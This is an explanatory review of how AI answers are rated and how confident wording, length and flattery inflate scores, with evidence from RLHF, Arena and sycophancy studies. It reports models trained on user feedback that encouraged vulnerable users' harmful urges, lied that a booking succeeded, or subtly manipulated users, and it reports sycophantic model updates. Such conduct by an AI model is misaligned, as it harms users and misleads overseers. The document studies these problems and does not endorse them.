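# Generic persuasiveness in AI evaluation when the raters are not the users

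## How AI answers are scored, and why the scorer may not be the user

Generic persuasiveness means the features of an AI answer that raise its score with most readers whether or not the answer is good. The usual examples are confident wording, length, citations and plausible reasoning. People or other AI models read what a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has written and score how good it is. Developers use these scores to compare models and also train models to earn higher ones. An inflated score can therefore mislead a buyer, and training on it can teach the next model to repeat the features that inflated it.

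The person or model that scores an AI answer (the rater) is often not the person who asked the question and will use the answer (the recipient). A detached rater did not ask the question and gains nothing from the answer. Such a rater has little reason to favor an answer for praising the recipient, but may still mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

### From a question to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their plan to sell coffee by subscription is sound. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI might have handled such a question when training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts (the texts users type) came from OpenAI's customers. Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine answers to a prompt from best to worst. They had to infer what the customer wanted, and skipped the prompt if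 that was too unclear.

A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' scores and stands in for the raters during the rest of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likens the task to predicting the number of stars in a customer review from its text. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the contractors' choices under this rule:

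probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the rule predicts that A wins half the time. It predicts that A wins about 73% of the time with a one-point lead and about 88% with a two-point lead.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025) describes it in much the same way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For InstructGPT, the last step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Whatever had swayed the contractors when they ranked the examples could keep raising the scores of answers that no contractor read.

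Comparing models takes fewer steps. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns the votes into a ranking with the same rule, but scores models rather than single answers. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

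### Who rates

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they are recipients. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly detached, although contractors had also written some of the prompts. Other datasets are harder to place. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes early work at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers wrote a message to the model and then chose the better of two replies. They do not count as detached because they had asked the question, even if few of them needed the answer. Visitors to the voting site in *RSI Arena* (2026) could write a question or draw one from a bank, so the votes come from both recipients and detached raters.

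One reason to use detached raters is to keep out personalised flattery, which is praise, agreement or tailoring that raises the score because it suits the recipient. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's own users, as a likely contributor. A small group of users had tried the update before launch and seemed to like it.

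*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters who are not the users are harder to exploit individually. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so training cannot reward it for playing on that person's weaknesses. Training can still reward generic persuasiveness, meaning tricks that work on average across all the annotators. The paper makes an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals something about them. Its experiments did not test this argument, since they used simulated users and did not compare the two kinds of rater.

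Using raters who are not the users has drawbacks. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. Splitting the roles is difficult in a conversation of several turns, Lambert notes, because the conversation has to continue in real time, so its author needs to choose the replies. A separate rater must also guess what the user wants. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), annotators who judged on another person's behalf often failed to work out what that person would prefer.

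### What the rater does not see

Blinding means hiding from the rater which system wrote the answer or who asked for it. This is a separate choice from who rates. Arena's voters are the users who asked the questions, but they still vote blind. The models' names appear only after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

Hiding the system's name is meant to keep its reputation from affecting the scores. Showing a name can have a large effect when the raters are AI models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points, and the label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text. Labels that don't name a brand can also shift scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae,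 Kim and colleagues had ten models score sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The average score was about 4.9 when the label read "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it read "another language model", regardless of which was true.

Models can favour their own answers even when the answers are unnamed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank one another's unnamed answers. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Because they were all ranking the same answer, a difference in quality cannot explain the gap. Revealing the names changed it by less than a tenth of a position. In the blind part of the experiment by Chae and colleagues, however, the judges showed no general preference for their own work after statistical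 controls. Those judges saw only ready-made sentences that every model had picked from one shared list. The two tasks are very different, but the most likely explanation is that a model's prose has distinctive features that remain when its name is hidden.

Evaluators can also hide who the user is and what the user thinks, so that the rater neither goes easy on the user nor defers to their opinion. The evidence here concerns models in conversation, so applying it to models as raters is an inference. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged a story more gently when it was presented as the user's own than when it was presented as a narrator's. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that models give way more readily in conversational feedback than in a task framed as evaluation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) put a sentence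 such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option, to measure how often models give up an answer they would otherwise get right and agree with the user.

A user's view can be hard to remove from a question. If someone writes "I'm sure this plan works, but please check it", an evaluator who deletes the opinion changes the task. A detached rater can at least read it as someone else's opinion.

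### What a score is made of

It helps to treat a score as a sum:

score = quality + personalised flattery + generic persuasiveness + noise

Quality is the score an answer would get from a rater who could check everything. It includes how well the answer fits the recipient's needs, so tailoring counts as flattery only where it raises the score without improving the answer. Noise comes from chance factors in the rater or the moment, such as mood. Score inflation is the score minus quality. Averaged over many raters, the noise tends towards zero, and the remaining inflation is personalised flattery plus generic persuasiveness. Treating the score as a sum of these parts is a simplification, since they can interact, but it shows which remedy works on which part.

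In the coffee plan, the user expects to spend £40 on advertising for each new customer, earn £4 a month from that customer and keep the customer for two years. If customers in this trade actually leave after six months, each one brings in £24 and costs £40, so the plan fails. One wrong answer only praises the user's energy and taste and agrees that the plan is sound. Another wrong answer runs to 900 confident words, does the sums correctly from the two-year figure and cites six reports, but the one on customer loyalty is about software subscriptions.

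A detached rater will probably notice that the flattering answer is weak, because the praise is for somebody else and the answer contains little besides praise. The long answer is much harder to fault because its arithmetic is right and its sources exist. To find its mistake, the rater has to open the right report and ask whether it applies to coffee. A rater with a few minutes per answer and nothing at stake may well not do that. The user, who has savings at risk and may know the trade, might do better at finding it.

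More raters would not help much with the long answer either. Averaging four independent ratings does halve the random error of a single one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of ratings on other people's prompts, has three to five annotators for each sample and averages the three who agree most. But if the six citations mislead most annotators, that rule may discard the one who was not misled. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most of the major RLHF papers give no such figure, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

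Raters share some errors, and these do not average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also became more likely to cast them. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, though, because a stricter standard applies to both answers and largely cancels out when a voter compares them. Generic persuasiveness does not cancel this way, because one answer usually has more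 of it than the other.

Having people other than the user rate answers reduces personalised flattery, and averaging scores reduces noise. Neither by itself reduces generic persuasiveness, so a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers will tend to keep persuasive answers as well as good ones.

### When style is evidence of quality

Not every effect of style on ratings is inflation. People who know a subject often write with more confidence and detail, and can say where their facts come from, so a rater who cannot check everything can reasonably use these signs. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers, who had not written the questions, to rate answers from several models. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but they say they cannot tell which influenced the other. When they checked a subset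 of answers themselves, those in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, so raters had some grounds for treating complexity as a good sign in that subset.

Style can also be valuable in itself. Lambert argues that manner and content are hard to separate, and that a model delivers value by being more enjoyable to use. How much weight style should carry depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who give evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide on the public's behalf. If the public's representatives simply like bullet points, a designer who accepts their authority has no error to correct. But whether the coffee plan will lose money is a question of fact, so a liking for bullet points should carry no weight in answering it.

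To separate inflation from honest evidence, a study has to hold an answer's content fixed and vary one feature of its style. Ordinary ratings don't allow this, because long answers also tend to contain more facts, lists and technical terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both answers in the pair were machine-rewritten. The study compared AI raters' choices with the majority choice of three human raters, which can show where AI raters disagree with people but not whether the people were misled.

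For that, researchers also need to know which answers are correct. Instructions to change the tone can also change the substance. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, refusals to answer rose from 3.5% to 24%, which is one reason they needed their own check of the facts. Once researchers know which answers are correct, they can measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. In the coffee case, they would keep the two-year mistake in both versions and make only one of them confident. If more raters then accept the confident version, the increase is inflation. How much harm this inflation does outside the experiment depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy in the answers that raters normally see, and training a model to score highly can weaken that link.

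## What separating raters from users removes

Flattery tends to work on the person who receives it and to make onlookers suspicious. The case for using raters who are not the users rests on this difference. Most of the evidence for this difference comes from research on people flattering one another. Only a few studies compare users' ratings of an AI with outsiders' ratings.

### Why praise works on its target

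Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, review why flattery works. Most people think well of themselves, so praise matches what they already believe and they often don't ask why someone is offering it. Praise is also pleasant to hear and makes people feel they owe something in return. Observers don't experience these effects, so Rogers and colleagues, drawing on Vonk (2002), argue that they are more likely than recipients to suspect a selfish motive. In their own experiments, with 4,612 participants in all, observers often thought that leaders who did favours for flatterers were naive.

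Flattery may affect scores less than it affects liking. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier studies of ingratiation, which means trying to be liked through praise, agreement or favours. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a clearly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects also depended on whether the person judging was the target of the ingratiation or an observer. Scoring an AI answer is more like evaluating performance than liking someone, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide.

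It is less clear that onlookers are suspicious of flattery from a chatbot, since it has no promotion to gain. Recognising the flattery does not seem to protect recipients. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer raised people's evaluations even when they knew it was insincere.

The best evidence on onlookers comes from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its user too much. Each of the 877 participants read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. In the later studies, the researchers had told the chatbot either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The readers' judgements of sycophancy fell into three groups, which the researchers named obsequiousness, uncritical agreement and excitement.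 Readers who saw more obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery or eagerness to please, tended to view the chatbot less favourably. Those who saw more excitement tended to view it more favourably, and the results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

These correlations are between answers from the same reader, so some readers may have called a chatbot obsequious because they already disliked it. Still, the pattern suggests that outsiders discount open grovelling more than enthusiasm. Enthusiasm is a form of generic persuasiveness because a chatbot can be enthusiastic with anybody.

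### What happens in job interviews

In job interviews, sometimes the interviewer rates the candidate and sometimes an observer does, so the two kinds of ratings can be compared numerically. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015 to measure how strongly candidates' use of impression management (attempts to control how others see them) correlated with higher ratings. The table gives the correlations for interviews, corrected for unreliable measurement, with 95% confidence intervals. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

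| Tactic | Interviewer rates | Observer rates |
|---|---|---|
| All impression management | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35), 23 effects | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29), 8 effects |
| Self-focused, mainly self-promotion | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40), 15 effects | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46), 4 effects |
| Other-focused, mainly ingratiation | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33), 8 effects | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13), 4 effects |

The overall correlation between candidates' tactics and their interview ratings is about 60% lower when an observer does the rating instead of the interviewer. The correlations for ingratiation and self-promotion are each 57% lower. Ingratiation is personal, because the candidate praises a particular interviewer or agrees with that interviewer's opinions. Self-promotion is mostly generic, since a candidate can describe the same achievements to anyone. The overall drop fits the idea that separation weakens flattery, but the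 equal drop for self-promotion suggests that separation doesn't only remove what is personal.

Peck and Levashina attribute the gap to mental workload. An observer only has to judge, but an interviewer has to ask questions and keep the conversation going at the same time, which makes it hard to separate a candidate's self-presentation from their suitability. They had also considered the opposite prediction, that an interviewer who listens actively would filter out self-presentation tactics better, but the results went against it.

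The workload explanation accounts for the fall in both tactics, but it makes the result less useful for AI. Users and detached raters both just read the chatbot's answer, with no interview to run, and the raters may well be in more of a hurry. So the protection that observers seem to have against self-promotion may not extend to people who rate confident AI answers.

The interview evidence is also limited. The interviewers and observers mostly come from different studies, and candidates in the observer-rated studies used these tactics less. Other differences between the studies could matter too. For example, the correlation was 0.36 for people already in the labour market and only 0.15 for students. For self-promotion, the observers' interval is wide enough to include the interviewers' figure of 0.30, so the data do not rule out that observers were just as impressed. Candidates may also deserve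 some of the points they gain with these tactics, because someone who describes real achievements may be the better candidate. Peck and Levashina leave open whether impression management contaminates the ratings or is relevant to the job.

### How recipients rate an agreeable AI

Experiments with AI show that recipients reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person who had posted one of four disputes on an online forum, whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The model either affirmed what they had done or expressed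 disapproval of it.

In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 points for the real conflicts, or roughly 9 to 15%. The higher ratings are hard to attribute to better advice, because participants who received affirmation became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the messages they wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

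One of the experiments also varied who participants thought had written the reply. They rated it higher when they thought a person had written it, but sycophancy swayed them under either label. Hiding the source from a recipient would therefore do little to reduce the effect of flattery.

Part of these gaps could be a penalty for criticism, because the comparison was always with a reply that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

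In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. An "objective" persona judged claims on their merits, a soft and a hard sycophantic persona agreed with the user to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions served as an ordinary model for comparison. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the hard sycophant on 8.7%.

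In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They then rated it on five-point scales. After statistical adjustment, the objective persona scored lower than the baseline by these amounts:

- 0.78 points for respect (95% interval 0.53 to 1.03)
- 0.64 points for satisfaction (0.39 to 0.90)
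- 0.52 points for trust (0.25 to 0.78)

It also scored below both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already very agreeable. On three tests of opinion, the baseline sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time. Making an agreeable model more agreeable may therefore do little to raise users' ratings, while making it less agreeable lowers them considerably.

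Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so they cannot tell whether participants disliked being contradicted or disliked the model's tone. The difference matters because a rater with no stake in the argument has little reason to resent a contradiction but could still mark down a cold tone.

In the second study, 198 different people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas. A separate model then graded the final emails without being told which persona had helped. Emails revised with a more agreeable persona did not score significantly better or worse. The grader had no part in the revisions, but it scored the users' writing rather than the AI's feedback, so the study doesn't show how an outsider would have scored that feedback.

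Recipients also seem to lack onlookers' suspicion of flattery. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with an adviser about how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. The adviser was either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. Advisers who seemed more sycophantic also seemed less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both kinds of adviser. Rogers and colleagues describe the reverse in observers, who see flattery as a tactic.

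Participants rated the AI's advice much higher in quality than the human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations. The AI affirmed the advisee in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The whole gap in ratings shouldn't be credited to flattery, because the AI also gave more facts and reasons and wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the humans. A detached rater would have seen those differences in length and content too.

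### When users and outsiders rate the same conversations

None of these experiments asked outsiders to score the same AI replies, so they cannot show how much of the extra score would have disappeared. Two other studies collected ratings from both users and outsiders for the same conversations.

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) used 1,920 conversations in which crowdworkers had acted out emotional situations with four chatbots and then rated them. They collected new ratings of these conversations from outsiders. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.32 for individual conversations but 0.97 for whole chatbots, which suggests that outsiders can reach much the same average verdict on a system as users while disagreeing with them about particular conversations. However, the 0.97 figure rests on very few systems, and the outsiders could reliably tell only one chatbot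 apart from the rest. When the researchers compared rank orders, the correlation dropped to 0.61 and was no longer statistically significant.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used more recent models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. People talked to them about either an emotional experience of their own or a factual topic, then rated the conversation. Three outsiders also rated 96 of the 314 conversations. The correlation between users' and outsiders' preferences was 0.35 in the factual conversations and 0.14 in the emotional ones, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

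In the same study, how much users liked a conversation correlated strongly with how much they felt the system talked like them (0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings). Outsiders judged the similarity of style quite differently. In one conversation, the user started formally and drifted towards the system's casual tone. Outsiders rated the similarity 4.33 out of 5, while the user rated it 2, perhaps because the user was the one who had to adjust. Outside raters would thus be less likely to reward a model for making its user feel at home.

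Much of the disagreement behind these low correlations is noise, so they don't show how much flattery separation removes. Outsiders barely agreed with one another in either study, scoring between 0.05 and 0.11 in the first and below 0.25 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If single raters agree at 0.25, the average of three can correlate with users' ratings at no more than about 0.7, even if users and outsiders value the same things. Noise in the users' own ratings would lower this limit further.

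Raters can read carefully and still have low agreement. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counsellors created AI patients for training, and other counsellors compared two versions of each. These outsiders saw less improvement in the improved versions than the creators did. They often noticed the same behaviour but disagreed about whether it was good. For one pair, a counsellor preferred the patient who left room for questions, while another found that patient formulaic and robotic.

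An AI rater's scores can be closer to users' scores than those of human outsiders are. Svikhnushina and Pu also gave the conversations to GPT-4 with detailed instructions, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the users' scores, against 0.32 for the human outsiders. GPT-4's scores may have been less noisy, or it may have given high scores for the same things as the users, including things that a careful judge would discount. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no independent measure of how good each conversation was.

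When an outsider scores a conversation lower than its user did, the outsider may have ignored flattery that inflated the user's score, or may have missed a real strength of the answer, that it suited the user's needs. This ambiguity affects all the direct comparisons between users and outsiders. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need both groups to rate the same answers to questions whose correct answers the researchers know.

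### Why a model cannot single out a rater it knows nothing about

The studies so far measure how people respond to existing answers. Training adds another problem, because a model can learn which users are easiest to please. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge.

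Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from background details in the conversation, even when those details included no statement that the user was gullible. The model scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests as it had before training, because those tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

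Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while sensible advice earns 0 from everybody. A model that encourages all its users earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, so training would discourage this. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else sensible advice earns +0.02 on average, which is more than the 0 it would earn by giving everyone sensible advice. Training will tend to produce this second strategy if the model can tell the users apart.

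Now suppose that the scores come from a common pool of raters, 2% of whom are gameable in the same way, and that each answer goes to a random rater. The model may still recognise a vulnerable user, but that user no longer gives the score. Encouragement scores −0.96 on average whoever asked the question, so targeting it at vulnerable users no longer raises the model's score. Generic persuasiveness still does. For example, if 60% of raters give +1 to a confident tone and 40% give −1, confidence adds 0.2 on average to the score of every answer.

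This protection depends on keeping raters and users apart throughout training. Williams and colleagues also tried letting users do the scoring while a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but sometimes changed its form. When a booking tool kept failing, training without the filter taught the model to lie that the booking had gone through. With the filter, the model learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for an outside judge to recognise as manipulation.

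### What a detached rater may still reward

When a question includes the user's opinion, a rater who is not the user may see agreement with it as politeness or as a sign that the model understood the request. According to Naveed and Fain, earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found in human preference data that people can prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

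Raters who imagine being the user may also reward flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined being in a dispute rewarded affirmation at least as much as people discussing their own conflicts. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, but participants with no real stake in the dispute still rewarded affirmation. Raters are often instructed to imagine being the user. Numaya and colleagues, for example, told their outside raters to judge each conversation as if they were the user. Such an instruction may help a rater see what the user needs, but it may also bring back some of the flattery that separating raters from users was meant to remove.

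Datasets used to train models show a small preference for sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which a rater had preferred one to the other, and had GPT-4o label them for three habits: validating the user's feelings, being indirect instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. The first comparison covered 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and the second 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

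| Habit | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | Anthropic: preferred | Anthropic: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant in both comparisons, and those in framing are not.

Most of these ratings, however, came from people who had asked the questions themselves, including Anthropic's crowdworkers and the raters in two of the three advice datasets, LMSys and PRISM. Only the third, UltraFeedback, used a detached rater, GPT-4, and the combined figures do not show how much that dataset contributed. The result is therefore good evidence that preference data reward some sycophancy, but weak evidence that detached raters do. The preferred answers may also have been better in other respects, since the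 comparison did not hold their content fixed.

The lack of a difference for framing may matter more for detached raters, because a rater usually knows the situation only from the user's description. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that distance does little to reduce a model's acceptance of the user's framing. The researchers took forum posts whose authors had been judged in the wrong and rewrote them in the third person, so that the model was commenting on somebody else's behaviour. With the first-person posts, GPT-4o validated the author 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did. The rewriting cut this gap to 32 points, but the gap for accepting the author's framing rose from 34 points to 41. The model was giving advice, not rating answers, so applying the result to raters is an inference.

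With the coffee subscription plan, for example, the rater reads the mistaken two-year figure in the question and could take it for a fact about the business rather than an opinion the model should have challenged.

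## Confident wording and length

A rater who doesn't know whether the two-year figure in the coffee plan is right still has to score the answer. Confident wording and greater length are easy to see, and both tend to raise the score.

### Why readers treat confidence as evidence

A confident tone is some evidence of accuracy, because people who know an answer usually sound surer than people who are guessing. Suppose a writer gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and sounds confident in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

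| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Sounds hesitant | 12 | 24 | 33% |

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, produces the first percentage directly:

P(right | confident) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.75

A reader who accepts the confident answers and rejects the hesitant ones judges 72 of the 100 correctly, compared with 60 for a reader who accepts everything. Judging by tone is therefore reasonable here, but the reader still accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%.

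Now suppose the writer is a language model, and a developer trains it to win this reader's approval. A confident tone earns approval whether or not the answer is right, and a model can change its tone without learning new facts. Say that after training it knows as much as before but sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. It then gives 57 confident right answers and 38 confident wrong ones, so a confident answer is right 60% of the time, the same as any other answer. A reader who still relies on the old pattern gives each confident answer a 75% chance of being right, which is 15 points too high. The false positive rate has risen from 40% to 95%, and the reader now judges only 59 of the 100 answers correctly.

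Readers could correct for this after finding out which answers were wrong, but noticing a few mistakes may not be enough, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants who got no feedback were harder to persuade of an unhelpful assistant's false claims than of a helpful assistant's true ones, but in the final trial they trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as other participants trusted the helpful one. They may have been sure enough to keep their own opinion but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Detached raters are badly placed to make this correction. While the person selling coffee will learn within a year whether customers stay, the rater who scored the plan will probably never find out.

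### Errors that annotators missed in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone in 2023, using five models that are now several generations old. The models wrote summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for authoritative and persuasive answers, as if the model knew the topic well, and another for cautious and uncertain ones, as if it did not. A third asked for technical language, and a fourth for the short words one would use with a child.

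Some crowdworkers scored the answers for quality. Others marked errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the task.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
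| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors in cautious answers at a little over half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. The researchers' percentages are rough because each is based on no more than about 15 faulty answers. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

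Annotators missed many errors even though they were allowed to search the web. Checking facts takes effort, and another test in the same paper suggests that annotators let their general impression of an answer replace the check. The researchers slipped in answers that a model had written for a different question. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

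Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, and even the errors they noticed had little effect on the overall quality score. In a statistical model of these scores, a refusal lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on preference scores makes models more assertive. At any given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Llama 2's developers had used RLHF, while Command's had only fine-tuned it on preference scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways. Command reached similar quality scores while sounding more modest, which shows that a model can be rated highly without being as assertive.

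### Hedging and newer raters

Reward models also seem to favour a confident tone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that a reward model that can do a task should rank direct correct answers first, then correct answers with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. Every reward model tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A correction reduced this bias in all of them, so it is not inherent to learned scores.

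A reward model is a rater that is not the user, and it may exaggerate human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than human raters did. The models were closer to the human raters on lists and other structure. A developer who relies on a reward model can therefore reward technical-sounding language more than human raters would.

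People still respond strongly to tone as well. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports this overreliance in more than one language. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns of a conversation in which the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59% without the hedges. Their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% and 74%).

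Training for approval would remove that signal. Based on the same numbers, if acceptance were the reward, hedging a wrong answer would lower the model's reward by about 25 percentage points, even though the hedge protects the reader from the mistake. Dropping the hedge would be a simpler way for the model to avoid this loss than knowing more.

Imperfect hedging may put a model at an even greater disadvantage. In another version of the experiment, the AI hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high, and 69% of these hedges were on actual errors. When it mistakenly hedged correct turns, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When it failed to hedge errors, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people assumed that an unhedged answer was certain. None of the differences in this version were statistically significant. The experiment also studied people collaborating with an AI, so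 applying either result to detached raters is an inference.

### Longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgement

Readers can take length, like tone, as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Each person judged 40 randomly assigned questions for a fixed payment, so they were detached raters. Most also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered questions from a test of academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered questions from a trivia collection.

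In the main experiment, 179 people read model answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34 words. Answers without an explanation were about nine words long, including the statement of confidence. Different participants saw the same question in different styles, so the difficulty of the questions could not account for the results.

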